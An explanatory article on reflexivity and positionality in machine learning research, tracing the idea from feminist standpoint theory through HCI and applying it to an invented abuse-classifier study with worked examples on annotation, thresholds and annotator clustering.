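# Reflexivity in machine learning research: stating the researchers' position, social context and power as part of the method

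## Where the idea comes from and how it reached machine learning

Reflexivity is the practice of examining, throughout a study, how the researchers and their circumstances shape its questions, methods and conclusions. It is familiar to anthropologists and sociologists, who learn about people by talking with them and get answers that depend on who is asking. Machine learning researchers came to it later, largely through feminist philosophy of science and research on how people use computers, and they still dispute how much of it belongs in a technical paper. A related term, positionality, means a person's relation to a topic and the people it concerns, as shaped by social identity, training, employer, place and commitments. A positionality statement is a passage in a paper where the authors explain how their position shaped the work.

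A supervised machine learning study produces a model, a program that learns a task from examples with the answers attached. In an invented example, five university researchers with a grant from a social media company want a model that flags abusive posts. They first decide what counts as abuse and what happens to a post once the model flags it. Then they collect 20,000 public posts in English, and annotators label each one "abusive" or "acceptable". Annotators are people or, now often, a language model; here three people read each post and the majority decides. The researchers set aside a fifth of the posts and train the model on the rest, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, they run the model on the posts they set aside and report a metric, such as the share of those posts on which the model's output matches the label.

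The five researchers bring a position to each of those decisions. A position is different from a bias, which is a deviation from some standard. Statisticians define the bias of an estimate as its average value over many repeated samples minus the true value, so if 4 per cent of posts are abusive and the labelling procedure yields 7 per cent on average, the bias is three percentage points. A position is not a deviation from a standard. One researcher has never received a threat online and another gets them weekly, but neither experience is the correct one from which the other deviates. Either position might lead to a bias, or help its holder notice one. No instrument measures abuse, so the "true" 4 per cent is whatever some trusted group of readers would conclude after careful reading. Those readers have to be chosen before the team can measure its bias, and the team's position may influence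 the choice.

### Haraway, Harding and Collins

The best-known argument that all knowledge comes from a particular position is Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988). Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, saw problems in two approaches feminist critics had taken to science. Some had adopted a strong social constructionism, which treats every scientific claim as a move in a contest for power. This helped them challenge hostile science, but it applied equally to their own claims and left them no ground for calling a sexist theory false. Others held out for a truer science and risked accepting the old picture of an observer outside the world. Haraway wanted to recognize that all knowledge is historically contingent while keeping a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of a real world.

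Haraway develops her answer through the example of eyesight. People use vision as a metaphor for detached knowledge, the "view from nowhere", but no actual eye works like that. A dog has few receptors for colour, an insect has compound eyes, and a spy satellite has a camera and a chain of signal processing. Each builds its picture actively and leaves things out. Haraway calls the claim to see everything from no particular place the "god trick". She objects to it on moral grounds as much as optical ones, because nobody can hold an observer to account when there is no location to examine. She rejects relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, for the same reason, since a relativist claims to be everywhere equally and so also avoids answering for a location. Her alternative is partial knowledge from an identified position, which other people can connect to their own knowledge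 or contest.

Haraway thought there was good reason to trust views from below, since people subject to power have a decent chance of seeing through the god trick. But she denied that such views are "innocent" or that anyone has them by birth. "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science; critical positioning does," she wrote. The idea that a person's identity settles what that person knows is therefore nearly the opposite of what the essay argues.

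Haraway offers little procedure. Sandra Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) offers more, and it starts from a disagreement about why published research contained sexist assumptions. Many of the feminist biologists and social scientists who found these assumptions blamed carelessness, and thought that applying the existing methods strictly would remove the errors. Harding, a philosopher, thought this was only part of the answer. Scientists remove personal values from their results mainly by repeating each other's work. This exposes values that differ between teams, because the results differ too. But repetition reproduces any assumption that every team shares, and the method includes no step for finding it.

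Majority voting in the abuse study has the same weakness. Suppose each of the three annotators mislabels one post in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same post, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. If they all mislabel the same posts, because all three misread a slur that its targets have reclaimed as a friendly word, the error stays at 10 per cent. The annotators then agree perfectly, so a team that treats agreement as evidence of good labels would judge these labels to be good.

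Harding's remedy is strong objectivity, which requires researchers to study their own assumptions as well as their object of study, putting themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as what they study. She calls this practice strong reflexivity. She argues that shared beliefs work as evidence at every stage of inquiry: choosing problems, forming hypotheses, designing the research (including who is on the team), collecting and sorting data, deciding when to stop, and writing up. Conventional rules of method mostly govern hypothesis testing. They don't cover choosing problems or defining key concepts, so values can influence those steps unchecked. In the abuse study, for example, the team might spend pages on the metric and only a paragraph on what abuse is.

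Harding goes further and argues that a maximally critical study of scientists is possible only from the perspective of people whose lives scientific communities have marginalised. She concludes that research should take its problems and agendas from those lives, though the answers may well lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. She also holds that democracy-advancing values have systematically led to less distorted beliefs than other values have. This is a large historical generalisation, and she offers little support for it in the essay.

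The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) had by then described one such starting point in detail in *Learning from the Outsider Within*. In 1940, almost 60 per cent of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers. They cooked, cleaned and raised children in white households, which they saw up close while knowing they could never belong to them. Collins calls this the position of the "outsider within". One of her examples comes from Judith Rollins, who took domestic jobs for her fieldwork. Rollins's employers talked in front of her at lunch as though she were not in the kitchen, so she got out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing.

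Collins saw the same structure in her own discipline, sociology. Of the 145 Black sociologists who earned doctorates between 1945 and 1972, 21 were women. They had learned the discipline's assumptions thoroughly, and some of those assumptions did not fit their lives. According to Collins, such scholars typically notice omissions (they ask which women a finding about "women" covers) and distortions, such as the thesis of a Black matriarchy, which bore little resemblance to the mothers they had or were. Insiders who see the discipline's picture as normal have no such mismatch to work from. Collins thought that class, region, age and sexuality produced different expressions of a common standpoint, and that its outlines might be unclear to Black women themselves. She recommended that other sociologists also put more trust in their own biographies.

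### What standpoint theorists claim, and the main objection

Harding and Collins are standpoint theorists, working in a tradition that goes back to Hegel on master and slave and Marx on the working class. Disputes about standpoint theory tend to go in circles because the label covers claims of very different strength. The mildest is that social location shapes and limits what people know, which is hard to deny if "location" includes people's daily work and the concepts available to them. A bolder claim is that some marginalised positions give an advantage on some questions. Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls this the inversion thesis, because it implies that people dismissed as ignorant can know more than those of higher status. A third claim is that people have to work for a standpoint, usually together, rather than getting it automatically from their social location.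 In this full sense, a standpoint is a critical awareness of how that location affects what one knows.

Critics of standpoint theory also often claim it holds that all members of a group share some essential outlook, and that belonging to an oppressed group automatically makes a person know better. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either idea. If a standpoint takes work to achieve, people outside the group can do some of that work too. *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) concludes that men can achieve feminist standpoints and that white people can achieve Black feminist ones. Harding had earlier supported the point by noting that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. Members of a dominant group therefore cannot use their identity as an excuse for ignorance, which is the excuse Tilton's title criticizes.

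The serious objection is to standpoint theorists' advantage claim, that starting from marginalised lives leads to a more objective account of society. Susan Hekman pressed this objection in 1997, when she could find no argument for the claim. Calling one account "more objective" or "less distorted" than another requires a standard of comparison. If all knowledge is situated, that standard is situated too, and a theorist who ranks one view above another seems to rely on the view from nowhere that she has just ruled out. Philosophers know a version of this problem as the bias paradox, the subject of a paper by Kristina Rolin in a collection that Wylie introduced in *When Difference Makes A Difference*. A theorist can escape the problem by giving up the ranking, but then every perspective is as good as any other, which both Haraway and Harding refuse to say.

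Wylie replies that when people want a claim to be objective, they want it to have certain ordinary virtues. It should be coherent, survive different lines of inference, agree with what is well established, explain something, and fit the evidence, either closely in one place or broadly across many. People can tell whether one account fits the evidence better than another without a view from nowhere. No one can maximise all the virtues at once, so the right mix depends on the question. People in a certain position have an epistemic advantage on a particular question if they are more likely to reach claims with the right mix of virtues for it. Whether they do is contingent, so research has to settle it case by case. Wylie later recasts standpoint theory itself, in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, as a framework for investigating where social experience makes such a difference.

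Wylie's main illustration is a detective novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche, a Black domestic worker, solves a murder in the white family that employs her. The family talks in front of her because it assumes she is stupid. She sees the family's rubbish, runs its errands, and checks her guesses against what other domestic workers know. She has long practice at reading employers because her living depends on it, and she has no stake in the family's picture of itself. Her evidence is ordinary, but she can gather it because of her social position. Such a position can also limit what a person knows. Wylie takes from the philosopher Uma Narayan the point that oppression often cuts people off from education and theory. Workers in a Mexican export factory know intimately how managers squeeze more work out of them, but may have no way to find out why the factory moved there from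 West Virginia or when it will leave for Indonesia.

Blanche is a character in a novel, so her case shows only how an advantage could arise. Wylie's other case is real but fits her scheme less neatly. Archaeologists began to study gender seriously in the late 1980s, when women first made up more than a fifth of a generation in the field. Those who took up the subject challenged sexist assumptions in almost every area of archaeology and got questions about women and gender onto its research agenda. Yet nearly half of the attendees at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Many of them, it seems, had the social location without the critical standpoint, and the location alone contributed a good deal to these changes.

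The reply looks sound, but if advantage is contingent, nobody can infer it from a list of identities. In the abuse study, it is reasonable to conjecture that people who have been targets of abuse will recognise coded insults that others miss, but the team would have to check this. The answer would have no bearing on whether the same people are good judges of, say, how large a training set to use.

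### From philosophy into computing

In computing, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe asked related questions during long fieldwork among AI researchers who built expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from a human specialist such as a doctor. In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of essays published after her death in 1997, she asks what these designers assumed about users and about knowledge itself. She argued that they "delete the social", an expression with roots in the work of the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. They treated knowledge as something codified that an interviewer could extract from an expert's head, and left out the setting in which the expert used it.

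*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) recounts Forsythe's finding that the builders of expert systems also disregarded parts of their own lives. They used the word "work" only for writing systems, not for meetings, grant proposals or the tedious interviews with experts. When they described who made up "the lab", they left out the women who ran its office. Forsythe connected these habits with expert systems' well-known tendency to perform well inside a narrow area and then fail abruptly just outside it. The builders considered this purely an engineering problem, but Forsythe thought their tacit assumptions about knowledge were partly responsible. She argued this from observation, without comparing them to builders who held other assumptions, so the causal link remains an interpretation. It was still an early argument that unexamined assumptions could make an AI system work worse,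 apart from any question of justice.

Philip Agre criticised AI from inside the field. He took his doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988, and spent much of his time there reading phenomenology and literary theory on a fellowship from a foundation that supported military research. He became convinced that AI was stuck, but could hardly think of an alternative because his training had given him only the field's vocabulary. Outside critics made little progress either, since AI researchers would answer that they had misunderstood some basic point. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) recounts Agre's 1997 call for a "critical technical practice" that would question the premises of AI. People who build systems would keep building them while examining the assumptions built into them. If a "planning" program kept failing, for example,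 its makers would ask whether people really act by drawing up plans and carrying them out before they wrote a better planner. Agre had to work for years to see his field from outside, which is roughly what standpoint theorists mean when they say that a standpoint takes work.

Agre eventually left AI for the social sciences, and his proposal had the readiest uptake in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing and how it affects them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent two decades at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, drew directly on Haraway for her idea of located accountability. In Widder's summary, designers should locate themselves in the making of a technology, stay engaged with its effects and be ready to intervene in them. In 2005 Phoebe Sengers, who had trained in AI, and colleagues at Cornell turned Agre's practice into a method they called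 reflective design. Designers were to bring the unconscious assumptions behind a technology to the surface and build things that help users do the same. Shaowen Bardzell gave feminist HCI its name and agenda in a 2010 paper at CHI, the field's main conference. The qualities she wanted in design included pluralism, participation and self-disclosure, the last of which meant that software should make visible how it affects its users. A year later she and Jeffrey Bardzell extended self-disclosure to researchers, who were to state their own position and aims. This is close to what machine learning authors now call a positionality statement.

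Machine learning researchers paid little attention to social questions until the mid-2010s. In the introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green (2021) lists the scandals that changed this, including a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica on a risk-scoring algorithm used in American criminal courts. The algorithm mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Research on fairness grew quickly, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), now a main venue for work on the social effects of computing, first met in February 2018. Scholars of science and technology had argued for decades for ideas that most technologists ignored. These ideas then gained recognition or, as Green remarks, were recreated in some form.

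Much of the early fairness research dealt with bias in the strict sense, as a measurable deviation, and it ran into the problem of the standard almost at once. The company behind the court algorithm answered ProPublica that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides had a point, and a short identity explains why. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, V the share of flagged people who do, and T the share of reoffenders whom the algorithm flags. The share of harmless people whom it flags by mistake is then

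p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people an algorithm flags go on to reoffend, and the algorithm flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend. If half of one group reoffends, the algorithm wrongly flags 40 per cent of the members who do not. If 40 per cent of the other group reoffends, it wrongly flags about 27 per cent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect algorithm cannot equalise all three quantities. People have to decide which of them a court should care about most, and a defendant and a vendor may well disagree.

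Practitioners do not always welcome such questions. Widder interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023 and presented the results at FAccT in 2024, the year the conference recommended that authors include positionality statements. Many of his participants regarded ethics paperwork as a chore. One participant, the only woman on her engineering team, went through the release forms once and was then stuck with the job permanently. Ethical concerns carried much more weight when people could quantify or automate them than when they rested on someone's own experience. Widder found his participants partly through his own contacts and theirs, so the interviews are not evidence of how common any of this is. He adds that he is a man with a computer science degree, and that this made him part of the in-group for most participants, 57 of the 75 being men. This disclosure is useful to readers because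 the women in the sample may have held things back from him.

The outsider within now also appears in AI research. Raman and colleagues, three graduate students trained in computer science, recorded 16 hours of conversation about their own education and analysed it for recurring themes. In one introductory data science course, they had to predict insurance risk from medical records. As a routine step, students were told to delete as noise the people whose values lay too far from the norm. The three recognised themselves among the people deleted. The assignment included a discussion question about who was being dropped and whether the model might serve them worse, but then continued with the cleaned data. Testimony from three people cannot show how often courses teach data cleaning this way, but it does record the kind of omission that Collins thought an insider would overlook. The students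 noticed it at the time, but they attributed their unease to inexperience and did the exercise as set because an automatic grader would mark it.

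## Tracing how a team's position shapes its study

In the data science course that Raman and colleagues recalled, students discussed who was missing from their data, but nothing they said could affect the analysis. A team that wants its reflection to affect the study has to tie it to particular decisions, preferably before making them. The steps below combine parts of several published tools.

1. Each member writes down, alone, where they stand in relation to the topic: relevant identities and experiences, training, employer, funding, and what they hope the study will find.
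2. The team lists its decisions. In a machine learning study these include the problem, the categories, the source of the data, the annotators, the metric, the comparison (which existing method the new model has to beat) and the threshold (how high a score has to be before the team treats it as a yes).
3. For each decision, the members ask whether a differently placed team might reasonably have chosen otherwise and, if so, whether the result would change.
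4. If the result would change, or nobody can tell, they alter the design, test the alternative, or record the choice and their reasons. If it would not change, a short record is enough.

The third step is the hardest. "A differently placed team" is too vague to picture, so it helps to name someone, such as a content moderator or a user whose account was suspended by mistake. The word "reasonably" keeps the list short by requiring each alternative to have a reason that the team's members would accept as relevant, even if they would give it less weight. "The result" should mean the conclusion that the paper draws, because almost any change to a model's training changes some number slightly, and a team that counted those differences would find that every choice affects the result.

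The closest precedent for asking such questions in advance comes from laboratory studies. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, used a weekly exercise called a decision protocol. An outside researcher and a scientist fill in a four-box grid with a decision the scientist will soon have to make, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. The outsider asks questions but may not suggest values or preferences. The grid has no box for the scientist's own position, so the first step above is also needed.

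In *QUINTA*, Boyd (2025) tests the alternative in a real study of the #metoo movement, which she uses to demonstrate a set of questions for each stage of data analysis. The activist Tarana Burke began the "me too" movement in 2006, and a tweet by the actress Alyssa Milano made the phrase a viral hashtag in 2017. Earlier researchers had mostly sampled tweets at random, which favoured the conversation around Milano. Boyd, a computer scientist also trained in Black feminist theory, collected tweets by starting from both women and working outward, then built two networks. In one, she removed the points with few connections, as is usual, which brings out the main communities. In the other, she removed the points with the most connections to bring out small communities. Because she chose this second filter for that purpose, finding small communities would not prove that it is better. But readers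 can compare the two networks to see how much the results depend on a routine cleaning step.

### Three decisions in the abuse study

This section works through the steps with a fuller version of the invented study of abusive posts and a slightly different team. There are now four researchers, all at a US university: two computer scientists, a statistician and a doctoral student in linguistics. As before, one gets weekly threats and another has never had any. None of them has worked as a moderator or had a post removed. The social media company pays for only part of the work. The team's model is a classifier, which sorts items into categories. Five annotators instead of three label each of the 20,000 posts, giving 100,000 labels. The choice of annotators could affect the labels, and the company's money could affect several decisions, but the three decisions below are less obvious places to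 look for effects of the team's position.

The first decision concerns the definition of abuse. The team plans to show annotators each post alone, because the computer scientists learned the field using published datasets in which every post is a separate line of text. A moderator would expect to see the conversation, and so would two friends who insult each other for fun. Showing the conversation is a reasonable alternative, but nobody on the team can guess whether it would change the labels, so they run a pilot. They take 400 posts that users have reported and show a random half alone and the other half with the two preceding posts. The annotators call 122 of the 200 posts shown alone abusive, compared with 92 of the 200 shown with preceding posts. The gap of 15 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

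The pilot shows that the format affects the labels, but it can't show which format gives the right ones. The team decides to show the conversation because anyone who acts on a flag will be able to read it. The pilot used 2,000 labels, 2 per cent of the number in the full study.

The second decision is the comparison. One of the computer scientists built an older abuse classifier as a student, and the team had simply assumed that the new one should be measured against it. An engineer at the company would probably have picked the keyword filter already in use, and another laboratory might have given a general-purpose language model the written definition of abuse. The team tries all of them on the 4,000 posts it set aside for testing. The new classifier gets 142 posts wrong, the language model 188, the older classifier 205 and the keyword filter 251. The new classifier wins whichever comparison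 the team reports. A researcher's career explains the original choice completely, yet the finding does not depend on it, and one line in the paper is enough. (All four counts rely on the same labels, so this check could not have revealed a problem with the labels themselves.)

The third decision is one that the team did not notice making. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags everything above 0.5 unless someone changes the setting. Suppose the scores work as probabilities, so that about 30 per cent of the posts scoring 0.3 are abusive. Let *m* be the harm of missing an abusive post and *w* the harm of wrongly flagging an acceptable one. For a post with probability *p* of being abusive, the expected harm of leaving it alone is *pm*, and the expected harm of flagging it is (1 − *p*)*w*. Flagging does less harm when *pm* is larger than (1 − *p*)*w*, which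 means when

*p* > *w*/(*w* + *m*).

The default of 0.5 is therefore correct only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. The researcher who gets weekly threats considers a missed post four times as bad as a wrongful flag, which gives a threshold of 0.2. A user who earns a living from posting and has lost an account by mistake might hold the reverse view and want 0.8.

This time the result changes a great deal. Of the 4,000 test posts, 280 are abusive. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier misses 34 of them and wrongly flags 164 acceptable posts. At 0.5 it misses 86 and wrongly flags 56, and at 0.8 it misses 170 and wrongly flags 10. Accuracy, the share of posts that the classifier gets right, stays between 95 and 96.5 per cent at all three thresholds, so reporting only accuracy would hide the difference. More data would not settle which threshold is right, since people can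 agree on all these numbers and still weigh the errors differently. The team reports the results at all three thresholds and explains the assumptions about the two harms behind each one.

### What the published tools cover

Most published tools focus on the first step, mapping positions. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, includes a "positionality matrix" in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a workbook for teams planning AI projects. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) reproduces the matrix in a questionnaire meant mainly for officials who buy AI systems. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Stakeholder engagement process* (2025), written with the institute, has the same four headings as the matrix.

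Jacobson and Mustafa's social identity map, published in 2019, comes from qualitative social research. McMaster University Library recommends it to beginners in that field. *Social Identity Map* (2024) is a blank template adapted from it. *A Positionality Tool to Support Ethical Research and Inclusion* extends the map for leaders of participatory science projects, in which members of the public help to collect data or run the research. The five tools are therefore based on two originals.

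| Tool | What users write about themselves | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* | Personal characteristics; education and work; institution and team; socioeconomic history | Judge which affected groups they may misunderstand, and how closely to involve them |
| Ministry of Justice exercise | The same four headings, with permission to keep answers private | Look for missing viewpoints and for effects on their judgement of risk |
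| UNESCO assessment | The same matrix, after a question about the team's diversity | Choose which groups to consult |
| *Social Identity Map* template | Identities; how these affect their lives; related emotions and values | Reflect on their own social location |
| *A Positionality Tool to Support Ethical Research and Inclusion* | Identities and experiences; beliefs about knowledge; affiliations | Consider how each of these affects each part of the project's design |

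The institute designed the matrix to help a team work out whom it needs to talk to. In an earlier proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), the reflection is the second of four steps in planning how to involve the people a system affects, after listing the groups concerned and before choosing a method. This would help the abuse team, who might realise that none of them has ever had a post removed and arrange to interview people who have. But the matrix wouldn't lead them to consider the 0.5 in their software unless one of those people happened to ask about it.

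When officials using the UNESCO questionnaire buy a finished classifier, they have not chosen its categories or threshold and may not know what they are. UNESCO recognises this problem and suggests sending such questions to the companies bidding for the contract. The supplier's developers would then have to trace their own decisions.

The social identity map covers a person's life in more depth than the matrix does. FORRT's *Positionality Map*, a glossary entry, describes the map's aim as helping researchers see where their social location makes their work easier or harder. The template's third column, for emotions and values, could be useful to the abuse team, because the member who gets threats may be angry about them, and that anger may be part of why this member wants a low threshold. That possibility gives the others a reason to ask how their colleague arrived at a ratio of four to one,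 though it doesn't make the threshold of 0.2 wrong. It also gives them a reason to question the ratio of one to one, which they had accepted without thinking.

Of the five tools, only the participatory science tool connects users' position to a list of decisions. Its second part covers topic, research question, recruitment, data collection, data sharing, what participants get in return, and who governs the project. In one example, a project leader without a disability writes a protocol that requires a two-mile hike, when observations from a fixed spot would also be valuable. Machine learning teams would have to add the metric, the comparison and the threshold to this list. None of the five tools, as published, includes a step for testing whether a different choice would change the findings.

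### Evidence that the tools change decisions

There is little evidence on whether responsible AI tools, such as checklists, workshop guides and documentation templates, change what developers build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most evaluators ran small qualitative studies of whether people found a tool easy to use, and they usually did not check whether developers built anything differently after using it. People can happily complete a worksheet that has no effect on their work, so good usability results are weak evidence that a tool changes practice.

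In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of the social identity map, but on annotators rather than researchers. They asked 30 crowd workers to list their ethnicity, gender and ability and to note how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, marked the passages that seemed fair or unfair, and linked each passage to an aspect of their identity. One woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", but when she went back to it, she noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

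That is a change of mind about the kind of judgement an abuse team makes. However, every participant did the exercise, so we can't know how many would have noticed the same thing just by reading the text twice. Arzberger and colleagues had also deliberately loaded both texts with cues about fairness. The exercise also had unwelcome effects on some workers, who revisited painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages. Others answered as briefly as they could, including one man whose whole description was the word "Women".

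The evidence on researchers is better for the decision protocol, but it comes from very few people. Yaddanapudi and colleagues followed four early-career scientists on a German COVID-19 project through 12 weekly sessions, after a fifth dropped out for lack of time. The most common change was in whom the scientists thought their work concerned. When asked about the social aspects of the work, one scientist at first mentioned the security of the facility, but later counted society at large as having a stake in the work. In their results on science and society, Yaddanapudi and colleagues report changed behaviour for only one of the four. They had no comparison group, and the person who led the sessions also analysed them. An early report from CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, gives preliminary evidence from a 33-month study that such sessions make laboratory work more sensitive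 to its social implications without compromising the research, which partly answers scientists who expect the sessions to get in the way.

Some researchers state their position and then design the study around it. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) is a case study of a text-classification system in the public sector. Its first author had been an engineer on the team that built the system, and so was interviewing colleagues and analysing decisions made jointly with them. In response, the researchers fixed part of the analysis procedure in advance, let participants contest the reconstruction of events, and had the second author review all the coding. It is unknown whether these measures changed the conclusions, because nobody ran the study without them.

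On this evidence, a team can't expect filling in a matrix to improve its study. The stronger reason to trace decisions is that doing so leads the team to run checks, such as the pilot with 400 posts. These checks are ordinary experiments and are worth as much as any others of the same size.

### How the exercise fails

One kind of failure comes from asking these questions too late. If the abuse team first thinks about conversations while writing its paper, the alternative would require another 100,000 labels instead of 2,000. The team will almost certainly mention the problem in a sentence and leave the labels as they are. By then its members also have a result they would like to keep. A team that starts early still has to return to the questions later, since the abuse team could not have compared thresholds at its first meeting, before it had a classifier. *A Positionality Tool to Support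 Ethical Research and Inclusion* describes a biodiversity project whose leader first realises that people with limited mobility can't follow the protocol. The leader sees only later that an open data policy, which came naturally to someone at a university, was unsuitable for work on tribal lands.

Working alone is risky for a different reason. According to the same manuscript, people tend to dwell on their most marginalised characteristics and examine their privileges less. A researcher who has never been threatened, for example, may not think of that as an experience to write about, but a colleague can point it out. Boyd lets researchers work through her questions alone, because some teams lack the resources to involve the communities they study. This is fair, but a person working alone has to think of every alternative without help.

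Group discussion has limits too. It can miss an assumption that everyone shares, which is Harding's problem. All four members of the abuse team were content to show posts without their conversations, and an hour going through the list of decisions with a moderator would probably have exposed that assumption sooner than discussion among the four. People also aren't always frank in a group, especially a doctoral student whose supervisor is in the room. The Ministry of Justice tells participants that they need not share anything they would rather keep private. The procedure still works under that rule, because a member can propose a different threshold without saying which experience suggested it.

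The exercise can also become just a list of identities. The participatory science manuscript warns of a "laundry list" of characteristics, and says that the first part of its tool, used alone, can lead to "unproductive self-absorption". Some training sessions stop about there. In Manchester Metropolitan University's *Power and Positionality in AI* (2025), a 30 to 40 minute activity, participants write down five aspects of their background, consider how these might affect their work with data, compare notes in pairs, and finish with five minutes of general discussion. The organisers encourage them to think of specific examples, but the instructions do not ask anyone to write down a decision or reconsider one. With another ten minutes, a team in the middle of a study could have each pair choose one decision from the project and write down who might have made it differently and how the team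 could find out whether that matters.

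## Measuring whose judgments a dataset and a model carry

A team that records who gave each label can use the labels to measure how much its choice of annotators matters. Discussion may convince the team that the choice matters, but it can't show how much.

### How the mix of annotators decides a label

Suppose that one post in the abuse study contains a coded insult. Of the people who have never been the target of that insult (group A), 30 per cent would call the post abusive, compared with 80 per cent of those who have (group B). Five annotators vote independently, and the post gets the label "abusive" if at least three call it that.

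With four annotators from A and one from B, there are two ways to reach three votes. The B annotator calls the post abusive with probability 0.8, and then at least two of the four A annotators have to agree. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 0.348. If the B annotator calls the post acceptable, at least three A annotators have to call it abusive, which has probability 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or 0.084. Altogether, the chance of the label "abusive" is

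0.8 × 0.348 + 0.2 × 0.084 ≈ 0.30.

Now take two annotators from A and three from B. The A annotators cast no votes for "abusive" with probability 0.49, one with probability 0.42, and two with probability 0.09. The B annotators then have to supply at least three, two or one, which they do with probability 0.512, 0.896 and 0.992. The chance becomes

0.49 × 0.512 + 0.42 × 0.896 + 0.09 × 0.992 ≈ 0.72.

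| Group B annotators, out of five | Average share of votes for "abusive" | Chance that the majority label is "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% |
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 70% | 87% |
| 5 | 80% | 94% |

Majority voting exaggerates the mix of annotators, and training can exaggerate it further. If the dataset contains many posts like this one and the classifier can't tell them apart, it will learn to give them all a score close to the fraction labeled "abusive", which is 0.30 with the first set of annotators and 0.72 with the second. At the default threshold of 0.5, the first classifier flags none of these posts and the second flags all of them, although the team replaced only two in five annotators.

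If a dataset contains only majority labels, its users see the same label whether the annotators voted five to nil or three to two. If the team publishes every vote, users can see the split. If it also publishes an anonymous code for each annotator, they can see whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. They still can't tell from the votes which side is right.

The team also could not learn the figures of 30 and 80 per cent from five votes on one post. It would need about 20 annotators from each group to label the same post, which would make the 50-point gap between three and four times its standard error. Few datasets have that many annotators per item, so researchers who want to measure positions have had to find methods that work with fewer.

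### Finding positions in the labels

Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, used a well-known dataset of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Some 3,600 crowd workers had rated almost 160,000 comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution", with ten ratings per comment. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, below the customary minimum of 0.8. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, 5.57 men and 2.97 women rated each comment, so men could regularly outvote women when they disagreed.

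Cambo and Gergle use "model positionality" to mean a model's social and cultural position in relation to the people who build it, label its data and use it. They find that position by comparing the model's outputs with the judgements of people doing the same task. They call these kinds of methods computational reflexivity, and intend them to supplement a researcher's own reflection when there is too much data for anyone to read.

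The obvious way to start would be to sort the annotators by gender or age. But that assumes that members of a group judge alike, and in an earlier study of toxic comments, women agreed with one another less than men did. Cambo and Gergle therefore grouped people by how they rated. The difficulty was that each person had rated only about 445 comments, so two annotators picked at random would have had roughly one comment in common. Their solution, annotator fingerprinting, compares annotators by topic:

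1. A topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, describes each comment as a mixture of 13 topics.
2. For each annotator, the researchers sort the comments by the rating that the person gave and combine the topic mixtures within each rating.
3. This gives a table with a row for each topic and a column for each rating, which is the annotator's fingerprint.
4. The researchers compare two fingerprints by their cosine similarity. This depends on the proportions among the numbers and ignores their overall size, so someone who rated 100 comments can match someone who rated 1,000.

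The method loses information about what people react to within a topic, so two people may have similar fingerprints even if one reacts to swearing and the other to condescension. The comparison also ignores the order of the ratings, so it treats "toxic" as no closer to "very toxic" than to "very healthy". Cambo and Gergle acknowledge this latter problem and suggest other similarity measures.

Cambo and Gergle then ran a clustering program on the fingerprints, a step they call position mining. The program put 1,730 annotators in one cluster and 900 in another, and left the rest unassigned. Annotators in the larger cluster tended to rate rude comments as toxic, even when the writer was trying to improve an article. Those in the smaller cluster often rated such comments as healthy. Cambo and Gergle suggest that the first group cared more about civility and the second more about the quality of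 the article.

The evidence for two distinct outlooks is weaker than it looks. On a measure of how tightly groups hold together, the clusters scored 0.37, while every demographic grouping scored below 0.02. But the program had chosen the clusters for being compact, unlike the demographic groups. The test that separated the clusters on swearing and negative emotion also separated them on words about toys and driving. Part of the difference may therefore be that one cluster rated more comments as toxic, whatever they were about.

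The exercise was more informative when Cambo joined in as an annotator. Cambo rated 97 comments, chosen to range from ones the clusters agreed on to ones they strongly disagreed on, and expected to land in the middle of the larger cluster. Cambo's fingerprint instead fell near the border with the smaller cluster. Cambo later noticed that some comments repeated another editor's insults to complain about them, and that nobody could judge such a comment without seeing the rest of the conversation. The abuse team found the same flaw in its labelling task by running a pilot of 400 posts. A researcher may find it with less work by spending an afternoon labelling.

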